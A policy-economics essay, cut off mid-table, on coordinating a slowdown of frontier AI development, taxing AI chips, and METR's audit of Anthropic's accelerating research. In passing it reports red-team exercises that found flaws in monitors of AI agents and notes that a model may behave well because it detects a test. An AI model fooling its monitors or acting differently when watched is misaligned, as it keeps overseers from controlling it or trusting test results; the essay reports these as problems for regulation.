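Calls for a joint slowdown have multiplied since January. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a more capable swarm of agents could have turned the Hugging Face incident into a catastrophe. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call (Murphy, 2026).

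Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only one of them alone. It would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps would limit the rate of progress, and they require agreement among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. This division fits the incentives, because a developer loses little of its lead by admitting evaluators but would lose much of it by slowing down alone. If Gan is right, slowing down alone would also achieve only about a quarter of what a common rule could.

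The companies' written policies have the same condition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that critics held against it in November, as The Next Web reported. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that year that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

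Clauses like these protect a company from being the only careful one, but they also let one developer's lapse spread to the rest. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a promise to slow down whenever a named rival did would be more useful, because the rival would know that if it slowed down first, the company would follow.

The one exception to the pattern came after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development without waiting for anyone, according to Axios. The company had a specific failure to fix and would have had to answer for a repeat, so the pause was more like an airline grounding a faulty aircraft than a developer giving up ground to competitors. Still, it shows that a frontier developer can stop some of its work at short notice.

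None of this proves that the companies would keep their word if their rivals did slow down. A conditional promise is easy to make while the condition seems unlikely to be met, and it impresses legislators and customers. Accepting inspection is better evidence of willingness, because a company that planned to cheat would want to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited.

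### Bargaining with a few companies

With only three to five frontier developers, a government can negotiate with each of them. It could invite all their chief executives to one meeting, as the White House did in September, and keep a permanent team of inspectors at each company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Inspectors would be needed even if every company willingly agreed to slow down, because a company that secretly gained a month would still improve its chance of winning the $300 billion prize in Gan's example.

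The developers might welcome a binding rule. In that example, each expects about $48 billion from racing, after allowing for the delay and the chance of catastrophe, and nearly $160 billion under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita therefore suggests that a company need not be public-spirited to support regulation, since common limits also relieve it of the pressure to cut corners. This explains how a company can ask for rules while it races, even if its warnings are sincere.

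Companies that each stand to gain $110 billion also have reason to spend heavily on lobbying, and they may not ask for the rule that is best for the public. In Gan's model, a licensing system that kept a fourth developer out would hold the risk at 75 percent instead of letting it rise to 81 percent. It would also spare the other three a competitor, so they would want it even if it did nothing for safety. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

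In June 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was publishing its own legislative proposal on testing frontier models and intended to back it with substantial funding. The proposal may well be good, but legislators can consult few people who understand the systems and don't work for a developer. When a polluter lobbies against a carbon tax, officials can at least measure carbon dioxide themselves.

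Agreements among competitors may also break competition law. When rivals agree to release better products more slowly, customers wait longer for them, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

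American law leaves some room for such agreements. Justice Department guidance applies a rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of forbidding it outright. Gan would distinguish agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A government limit would avoid much of the problem because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal, and it would also bind a developer that refused to sign an agreement.

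A rule in one country can delay development only for as long as that country is willing to let others catch up. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and American companies use all of that lead to slow down. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that lengthening the takeoff period by six months would lower the risk from 75 percent to about 62 percent. A 12-month delay would lower it to 47 percent. Those are large reductions for a rule that needs no treaty, but most of the danger would remain, and the estimates exclude any danger from the Chinese systems.

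### Taxing companies with market power

Concentration also complicates the Pigouvian tax. A company with few competitors can charge high prices, so it already sells less than would be best for its customers. A tax makes it sell even less. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a tax equal to the harm can therefore leave society worse off when the polluter is a monopolist.

Imagine that one company sells an AI service that costs $20 per subscription to run. Nobody would pay $100, and each $1 cut in the price attracts another million subscribers. With no tax, the company earns most by charging $60 and selling 40 million subscriptions. The effect of a tax equal to the harm depends on how large the harm is:

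| | Harm of $20 per subscription | Harm of $70 per subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of subscriptions for society | 60 million | 10 million |
| Sold with no tax | 40 million | 40 million |
| Sold with a tax equal to the harm | 30 million | 5 million |
| Net gain to society with no tax | $1,600 million | –$400 million |
| Net gain to society with the tax | $1,350 million | $37.5 million |

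When the harm is $20, the company already sells too little, and the tax reduces its sales further. When the harm is $70, the tax is slightly above the best level of $60, but it still turns a loss into a gain.

Liability has the same problem. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist will release a system at the right time for society only if the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the total benefit to itself and its customers. Suppose a safe system would bring the company $10 billion and its customers $5 billion, and an unsafe one would do $30 billion of harm. The company would receive two-thirds of the benefit, so it should pay for two-thirds of the harm, or $20 billion. If it had to pay the full $30 billion, it would hold back some systems that were worth releasing.

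For a catastrophe, the correction would make little practical difference. If the harm were $5 trillion and the company's profit equalled its customers' gain, the right charge would be half the harm, or $2.5 trillion. A developer worth $400 billion could not pay either amount. The correction also applies only to a company without close rivals. When several developers are competing for a lead, each has a reason to develop too fast as well as to charge too much. The race is a reason to set the tax above the harm, and the high prices are a reason to set it below, so an official who knew the exact harm would still not know the right rate.

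## METR's review of Anthropic and what regulators cannot see

On November 5, 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR, one of the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed letting into frontier developers, had spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal records. Readers can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic removed it before publication. The two-market-failure model doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that regulators can measure the harmful activity, as they can with carbon dioxide. With AI, regulators have to infer a system's danger from tests, most of which the developer controls.

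### How METR measured the pace

The speed of Anthropic's research matters because AI now does part of it. If each model helps to build the next one, progress could keep accelerating and leave less time to test each system. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

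METR described its access to Anthropic as unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. The team worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

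The main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which makes it possible to compare a weak early model with a strong recent one even if no single test suits both. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The main result was that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date.

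| Way of estimating | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from varying the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure in the third row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It could also mean that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement, which rests partly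 on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased internal models, which outsiders could not do, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely.

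METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause. One researcher said staff used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

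Cotra shows how a twelvefold gain for employees could produce only a doubling for the company. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments, which matter equally in Cotra's simple model, so output grows with the square root of labour. With the same computing power, doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the labour needed today to roughly ten times. The agreement with the polls is suggestive, but staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

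### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and that METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the findings. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

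Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, agreed that they made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, because a list of what had made research faster would be useful to any competitor. But keeping the list secret would be commercially valuable even if disclosing it were safe, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

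An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, but Anthropic removed nothing. The review drew only on the company's internal risk report. Evaluators who see more secrets will probably have more of their evidence removed, so deeper access doesn't automatically leave the public better informed.

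Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped one planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. In Gan's model of the race, that division determines both the pace of development and the chance of catastrophe, and inspectors enforcing a common rule would need to know it.

Evaluators who depend on voluntary access have a reason to soften their criticism. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess. That rules out the most obvious conflict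 of interest, but the company still decides which evaluators get access.

### The August report and the threshold

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that people find hard to answer accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the February report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see.

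In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

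METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The public sentence matched the company's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how easily the true figure could lie on the other side.

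In early November, a filing for Anthropic's sale of shares said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, an amended filing announced that Anthropic had met it, based on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a safety document dated one day earlier said the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

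The measurements could not have settled whether the acceleration had passed the limit of 2. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and if AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration, its contribution may fall short of a doubling. Anthropic, whose conduct the threshold governs, decided how to interpret the evidence. A power company would be in a similar position if it chose its own emissions limit, owned the only meter and announced when it had exceeded the limit. Still, Anthropic accepted an inspection that no law required, and much of what the public knows about the problem comes from that decision.

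### A separate market failure

Suppose a government addressed both failures in the climate model by taxing AI developers for the harm they cause and subsidizing safety research that benefits everyone. To set the tax, officials would still need to know how much danger each system adds. Neither the tax nor the subsidy makes developers share what they know, so information asymmetry is a separate market failure.

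When outsiders can't see how careful each developer is, incentives that would otherwise work without any government also weaken. Suppose an insurer covers four developers, two careful ones with expected claims of $10 million a year each and two careless ones with $30 million each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges each of them $20 million. A careless developer could become careful for $8 million a year, which would prevent $20 million of expected harm. But even if the insurer noticed that the group's total claims had fallen, it would lower everyone's premium to $15 million, so the developer would save only $5 million, less than the change would cost. If the insurer could see which developer had improved, that developer's premium would fall from $30 million to $10 million.

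Tests are also less reliable than meters. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may also behave well because it detects a test, but nobody can run an equivalent real-world test for a catastrophe. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand how tests can mislead in this way.

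Some of what officials can't see is hidden from them, and some of it nobody knows. Bengio and colleagues list information asymmetry and gaps in scientific understanding as separate obstacles in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and METR's review contains examples of both:

| Question | Anthropic | METR | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do unreleased models score on benchmarks? | Knows | Saw the scores | Can see the combined index |
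| How fast are algorithms improving, and what might slow progress? | Has estimates | Saw the estimates | Redacted |
| How much computing power goes to safety? | Knows | Reached no conclusion | Not published |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | Staff disagree | Guesses 80 percent | Has only METR's guess |
| Do gains on well-defined tasks carry over to open-ended work? | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

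Under a disclosure law, a regulator could get answers to the first three questions within weeks. The law could also force a company to hand over its evidence on the last two, but the answers would remain uncertain until somebody did better research. An official who assumes a company is hiding every missing answer may demand documents that don't exist. Officials may also accept a company's claim that the science is uncertain when the company already has the relevant numbers.

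### What an audit is worth

David Baron and Roger Myerson analysed a similar problem in 1982, in which a regulator oversees a monopoly but only the monopoly knows its costs. The firm has a reason to say its costs are high. If the regulator believes it, the firm receives too much money, but if the regulator pays less to avoid this, a firm whose costs really are high produces too little.

For AI, suppose the service is testing before a release. The first month of tests prevents $100 million of expected harm, the second $80 million, the third $60 million, the fourth $40 million and the fifth $20 million. One type of developer can test for $30 million a month, perhaps because it built its systems to be easy to inspect, while the other type spends $50 million. The two types are equally common, and the government pays for the testing.

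If the regulator knew each developer's costs, it would ask the low-cost developer for four months of tests and the high-cost developer for three, and pay each exactly what it spent. But if it doesn't know them, the low-cost developer could claim to have high costs, collect $150 million for three months of tests and spend only $90 million. To get four months of tests from that developer, the regulator would have to let it make the same $60 million profit when it reports its costs honestly.

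The regulator can reduce that profit by asking less of the high-cost developer, which makes the lie less rewarding:

| | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer | Average net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 4 months for $120 million | 3 months for $150 million | $125 million |
| Costs unknown, same testing | 4 months for $180 million | 3 months for $150 million | $95 million |
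| Costs unknown, best offer | 4 months for $160 million | 2 months for $100 million | $100 million |

Even with the best offer, the public overpays the low-cost developer by $40 million and loses a worthwhile month of testing at the other developer. An audit that revealed each developer's costs would therefore be worth up to $25 million per developer. Of that, $20 million is money the public would save by not overpaying, and only the remaining $5 million, from the extra testing, is a gain to society as a whole. How much the audit matters depends partly on whether one minds developers making the extra profit.

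Governments seldom pay for safety tests, but the same difficulty appears when they require them. Requiring three months of testing from every developer would let the low-cost developer stop too early, while requiring four would make the high-cost developer spend $50 million to prevent $40 million of harm. Developers would lobby for the weaker rule by exaggerating their costs, and officials couldn't easily contradict them.

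The regulator doesn't need to audit every developer if the penalty for lying is large. Suppose it makes the offer in the first row, and a developer caught lying loses the $60 million profit and pays a $300 million fine. Auditing one in six claims of high costs would make lying unprofitable. With a fine of $1 million, the most that New York's new law allows for a first violation, the regulator would have to audit more than 98 percent of those claims.

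METR's review took about six person-months, so audits look cheap beside sums like these. It also changed informed outsiders' forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the change among forecasters at the group whose example supplied the figures in Gan's model of the race. Before the review, the most bullish of them gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all of them expected this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied partly on the 80 percent guess, whose supporting evidence Anthropic redacted, so an error by METR would have affected their forecasts too.

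### What the law requires

New American AI laws deal mainly with plans and accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours. Neither deadline applies to a doubling in the speed of research, because that isn't an incident. The first transparency laws do not focus on automated AI research, and *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that evidence on it came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

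Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month. The audits start in 2028. If Anthropic keeps up the pace METR estimated, then between METR's report and the start of 2028 it will make more progress than it would have made in two years at its old rate. Annual audits may also be too infrequent for a company whose own view of its threshold changed within a week.

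The federal government has had a framework for testing frontier models since August 2026 but hasn't published it, so outsiders can't judge which dangers it covers or what happens when a model fails. The White House Accord also promises outside auditors, but companies choose them and don't have to publish the auditors' reports. Of these measures, only the Illinois audits are both independent of the developer and required by law.

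Models that companies use only internally are the hardest to regulate. Many proposed AI regulations take effect when a model is released, including Guerreiro and colleagues' testing and approval rule. But a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research for months, and METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

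California does address internal use, by requiring large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could give officials an early warning that the public wouldn't get. But the developer both makes the assessment and writes the summary, and the two versions of Anthropic's August report show how much a summary can leave out without stating anything false.

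The clearest public statement that Anthropic had met its threshold appeared in a share prospectus. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about serious risks. A developer that stayed private would have no such duty, however dangerous its research became.

### Whether disclosure makes the race worse

More openness could backfire, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A developer that discovers a rival close behind may cut its testing to stay ahead, when it might otherwise have been more careful.

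Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined this information hazard in a model where each competitor trades safety for speed and an accident harms everyone. They compared races in which nobody knows any competitor's capabilities, each competitor knows only its own, or everyone knows them all. In their analysis, when capabilities are published, competitors who learn that they are close together take more risks, while those who learn that they are far apart have less to gain from taking them.

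Whether publishing developers' positions raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on how often the race is close. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent when two developers know they are level, 5 percent when they know one is far ahead, and 15 percent when neither knows where the other stands. If they are level half the time, publishing their positions raises the average risk from 15 to 17.5 percent. If they are level a quarter of the time, it lowers the average risk to about 11 percent.

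The leading developers seem to be close together today, so the objection is serious. They can already judge one another's progress from released models, so they would learn little from reports on those models. The scores of unreleased models are more sensitive. Competitors may have learned from METR's headline result, which was not redacted, that Anthropic was moving faster than they thought. The redactions protected knowledge of how to speed up research, which could help a rival whether or not the race was close.

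Developers could publish much useful information, such as accidents, failed safeguards and the results of safety inspections, without revealing who is ahead. News that a company has stopped can even help, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies are more willing to stop when they can see a rival stop. Developers could share the sensitive numbers with a regulator in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the full report without giving it to other developers.

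Confidential access also has drawbacks. Anyone who holds several developers' secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. The public would also have to trust the regulator, much as it now has to trust METR. These drawbacks might be acceptable if the regulator were enforcing a common rule. A developer that learned a rival was close could then do little about it, because the inspectors with confidential access would notice if that developer sped up.

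## Taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research

A tax on AI chips that pays for safety research is the AI proposal closest to a carbon tax combined with a research subsidy. Charles Jones raised it as a question at the end of his 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk. In slides from that July, he put it under the heading of getting developers to count the risk they impose on everyone else. He asks the question again in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He hasn't suggested a rate or said who should collect the tax.

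### Who would pay

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists two kinds of chip tax. Data centre operators would pay a tax on computer equipment, and importers or exporters would pay a tariff or an export fee. But the companies that pay these taxes may pass the cost on to others.

Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and the government taxes each one $6,000. If factories already make all the chips they can, the price is whatever buyers will pay for that number of chips. That is still $30,000 including the tax, so the chipmaker receives $24,000 and the tax raises money without changing how many chips buyers get. If factories can adjust their output, the chipmaker will pass on some of the tax. A monopolist facing the same kind of demand as the subscription company in the earlier example would pass on half, raising the price to $33,000.

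NVIDIA could absorb a large tax on its chips. It reported a gross margin of about 75 percent and an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A tax meant to make developers account for the risks of AI might therefore fall mostly on NVIDIA's shareholders, at least during a chip shortage.

A chip tax would still reach companies that a profits tax misses. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Sales tax exemptions, lower property taxes and faster write-offs for equipment currently encourage companies to build data centres. A government that wanted to make chips more expensive could start by ending these tax breaks. It would also have to tax the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, or the tax would mainly reward companies for switching away from NVIDIA's chips.

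### What it would raise

NVIDIA's data centre sales were $107.6 billion in that quarter, or about $430 billion a year at the same pace. The table shows what a tax on those sales would raise if purchases stayed the same, and if buyers paid the whole tax but kept their total spending constant:

| Tax rate | Revenue if purchases don't change | Revenue if total spending doesn't change | Fall in purchases in that case |
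|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $22 billion | $20 billion | 5% |
| 10% | $43 billion | $39 billion | 9% |
| 25% | $108 billion | $86 billion | 20% |
| 100% | $430 billion | $215 billion | 50% |

Raising the $100 billion a year that Jones calls easy to justify would take a tax rate of 23 percent if purchases didn't change, or 30 percent if total spending, including the tax, stayed the same. Raising his minimum of 1 percent of GDP would take 72 percent in the first case and nearly 260 percent in the second. These figures are based on NVIDIA's sales worldwide, so a tax on chips installed in the United States would raise less unless an export fee covered the rest. Other chipmakers' sales, which the figures leave out, would add to the total.

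IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* mentions safety research as a possible use of revenue from an AI tax, and compares the tax to the American gasoline tax that funds highways. One advantage of a chip tax is that the research budget would grow with the industry. NVIDIA's data centre sales rose 110 percent in a year, so a fixed tax rate on those sales would have more than doubled the budget. But if the tax or some other rule slowed the industry, the budget would shrink. Other causes would also compete for the money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to spend AI tax revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

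### The same chips do different work

Chips are easy to count, and a few companies sell most of them, but the same kind of chip may train a more dangerous system, answer customers' questions or test a safeguard. In Gan's model of the AI race, a developer moving at full speed still uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, so nearly half of a chip tax would fall on that use.

The developer could also move chips from one use to another. Suppose a 25 percent tax leaves it with 80 chips for every 100 it would have had:

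| | No tax | 20% fewer chips, same shares | 20% fewer chips, same pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Safety research | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Serving customers | 45 | 36 | 26 |
| Length of takeoff period | 18 months | 19.3 months | 18 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | about 72% | 75% |

The last column follows from Gan's formulas. The tax doesn't change what a month's lead is worth or how much danger a month's delay removes, so the developers choose the same pace as before and make up for the missing chips by using fewer to serve customers. A real developer needs the income from those customers, so it would probably end up somewhere between the last two columns, which differ by only three percentage points of risk. Neither risk figure accounts for safety research having fewer chips, because learning in the model depends on the share of computing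 power that goes to safety, not the amount.

Better algorithms would soon make up for the missing chips. In his July 2025 slides, Jones put the combined growth of computing power and algorithms at about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers would need about five weeks to recover from a 20 percent cut in chips. Setting them back by a year would take a 900 percent tax, which would make chips ten times as expensive.

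Some economists oppose any tax on computing power. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that it would raise the cost of every productive use, and quotes a Brookings study that likens it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* adds that chipmakers learn by producing, which lowers costs for later buyers. If this benefit spills over to other people, the correct Pigouvian tax on an ordinary chip could be a subsidy. Both objections are strong for chips that serve hospitals or shops, but much weaker for chips that train the most capable systems. The tax base is broad. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the quarter's data centre products, and smaller clouds, industry and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion.

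A government could tax only the largest training runs, but it would then need to check how each developer uses its chips. Anthropic dropped a similar check from METR's review. A tax on NVIDIA's sales would also put no pressure on Chinese developers, because the company's forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data centre computing to China.

### When dearer computing makes AI safer

Even a worldwide tax could raise the risk, depending on how safety and performance respond to computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power at a given price and divide it between the two. A developer's performance, *p*, and safety, *s*, are

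*p* = *B* × *X*_p^β

*s* = *A* × *X*_s^α × *p*^(−θ)

where *X*_p and *X*_s are the amounts of computing power spent on each. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The number θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Safety is expressed as odds, so an *s* of 9 means a 90 percent chance that the developer doesn't cause a disaster.

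Each developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of the total performance, and a disaster harms everyone. When chips become more expensive, developers buy fewer for both performance and safety. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but a weaker system is easier to make safe. If both amounts change by a factor *c*, safety changes by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). If the developers are identical, a higher price therefore makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

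For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so that quadrupling the computing power doubles performance. Two developers each have nine-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster, which leaves a 19 percent chance that at least one of them causes one. A tax then makes each developer halve both kinds of spending:

| Value of θ | Each developer's odds after the tax | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 to 1 | 22% |
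| 1.0 | 9 to 1 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 10.7 to 1 | 16% |

There is little evidence about the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger, which would favour cheap computing. But that finding comes from the chatbots of 2022 and is weak evidence about whether people could keep control of a much more capable system. If control quickly gets harder as systems improve, θ is high and the tax helps.

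The paper's general claims are also less certain than theorems, because the model is too complicated to solve exactly. The researchers instead computed the outcome for many combinations of parameter values and kept the claims that held in all of them. The model also assumes that computing power is the only input and that no developer can enter or leave the race.

### Helping the more careful developer

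A government with chip tax revenue might want to give cheap computing power to the developer that takes safety most seriously. Jensen and colleagues find that this often makes a disaster more likely if that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival. The following numbers are invented, but they show how it can happen when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster:

| Subsidy to the careful developer | Its chance of winning | Its chance of disaster if it wins | Rival's chance of disaster if it wins | Overall risk |
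|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| Small | 50% | 5% | 28% | 16.5% |
| Very large | 90% | 3% | 30% | 5.7% |

The small subsidy brings the careful developer level with its rival, and the rival cuts corners to keep up. The very large subsidy puts the rival so far behind that the careful developer can spend more on safety without losing its lead. In the model, a large enough subsidy to any single developer makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants. This assumes that developers care only about winning. A developer that also gained from finishing sooner would use some of its cheap computing power to go faster.

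Which developer should get the subsidy also depends on what "careful" means. In the findings above, the careful developer is the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. If it is instead the one that thinks a disaster would harm it more, the subsidy should often go to its less worried rival, which compromises on safety more easily under pressure. The worried developer won't compromise much anyway. An official could hardly tell from a company's public statements which kind of caution it has.

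These objections don't apply to funding safety research outside the race to develop AI. Jensen and colleagues note that their results don't apply to an organisation that cares only about safety. A university group that studies how to detect AI systems that fake good behaviour doesn't threaten any developer's lead, so a grant to it gives nobody a reason to cut corners on safety.

A chip tax is also one of the limits on resources that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues warn about. In their model, it would always delay advanced AI, but it would raise the danger if there were few enough companies for winning to be worth the risk. Investors who buy shares in frontier developers presumably believe that winning is worth the risk. If they are right, a chip tax would raise the danger in today's industry. But they may be ignoring the danger, in which case their investments are poor evidence that the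 risk is worth taking.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris. The same article describes a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which in the model makes private developers more careful too. Chip tax revenue could pay for such a project.

### A tax or a cap

A government that wants fewer chips in frontier training can set a price and let developers choose the number, or set the number and let the price adjust. If officials knew exactly what chips were worth to developers, they could get the same result either way. Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice matters when they don't know. In the simplest version, the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

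σ²(*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

where *c* is how fast the value of an extra chip falls as developers buy more, and *b* is how fast the harm from an extra chip rises. The variance σ² measures officials' uncertainty about demand. A tax is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a cap is better when *b* is larger.

Suppose demand for frontier training chips is equally likely to be low or high. The first chip is worth $40,000 more than its price if demand is low and $60,000 more if demand is high, and this difference falls by $5,000 with each additional million chips. Without a policy, developers buy 8 million chips if demand is low and 12 million if demand is high.

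If each chip does $20,000 of expected harm regardless of how many chips there are, a $20,000 tax leads to the right number whether demand is low (4 million chips) or high (8 million). A cap of 6 million is too loose when demand is low and too tight when it is high, and society loses $10 billion on average compared with the tax. Carbon dioxide is similar, because one more ton does about the same damage whether the year's emissions are high or low.

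Now suppose that chips do no harm up to some threshold, and that going past it brings a one-in-ten chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. Nobody knows where the threshold is, except that it lies between 6 million and 8 million chips:

| Policy | Chips if demand is low | Chips if demand is high | Chance of catastrophe | Average net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
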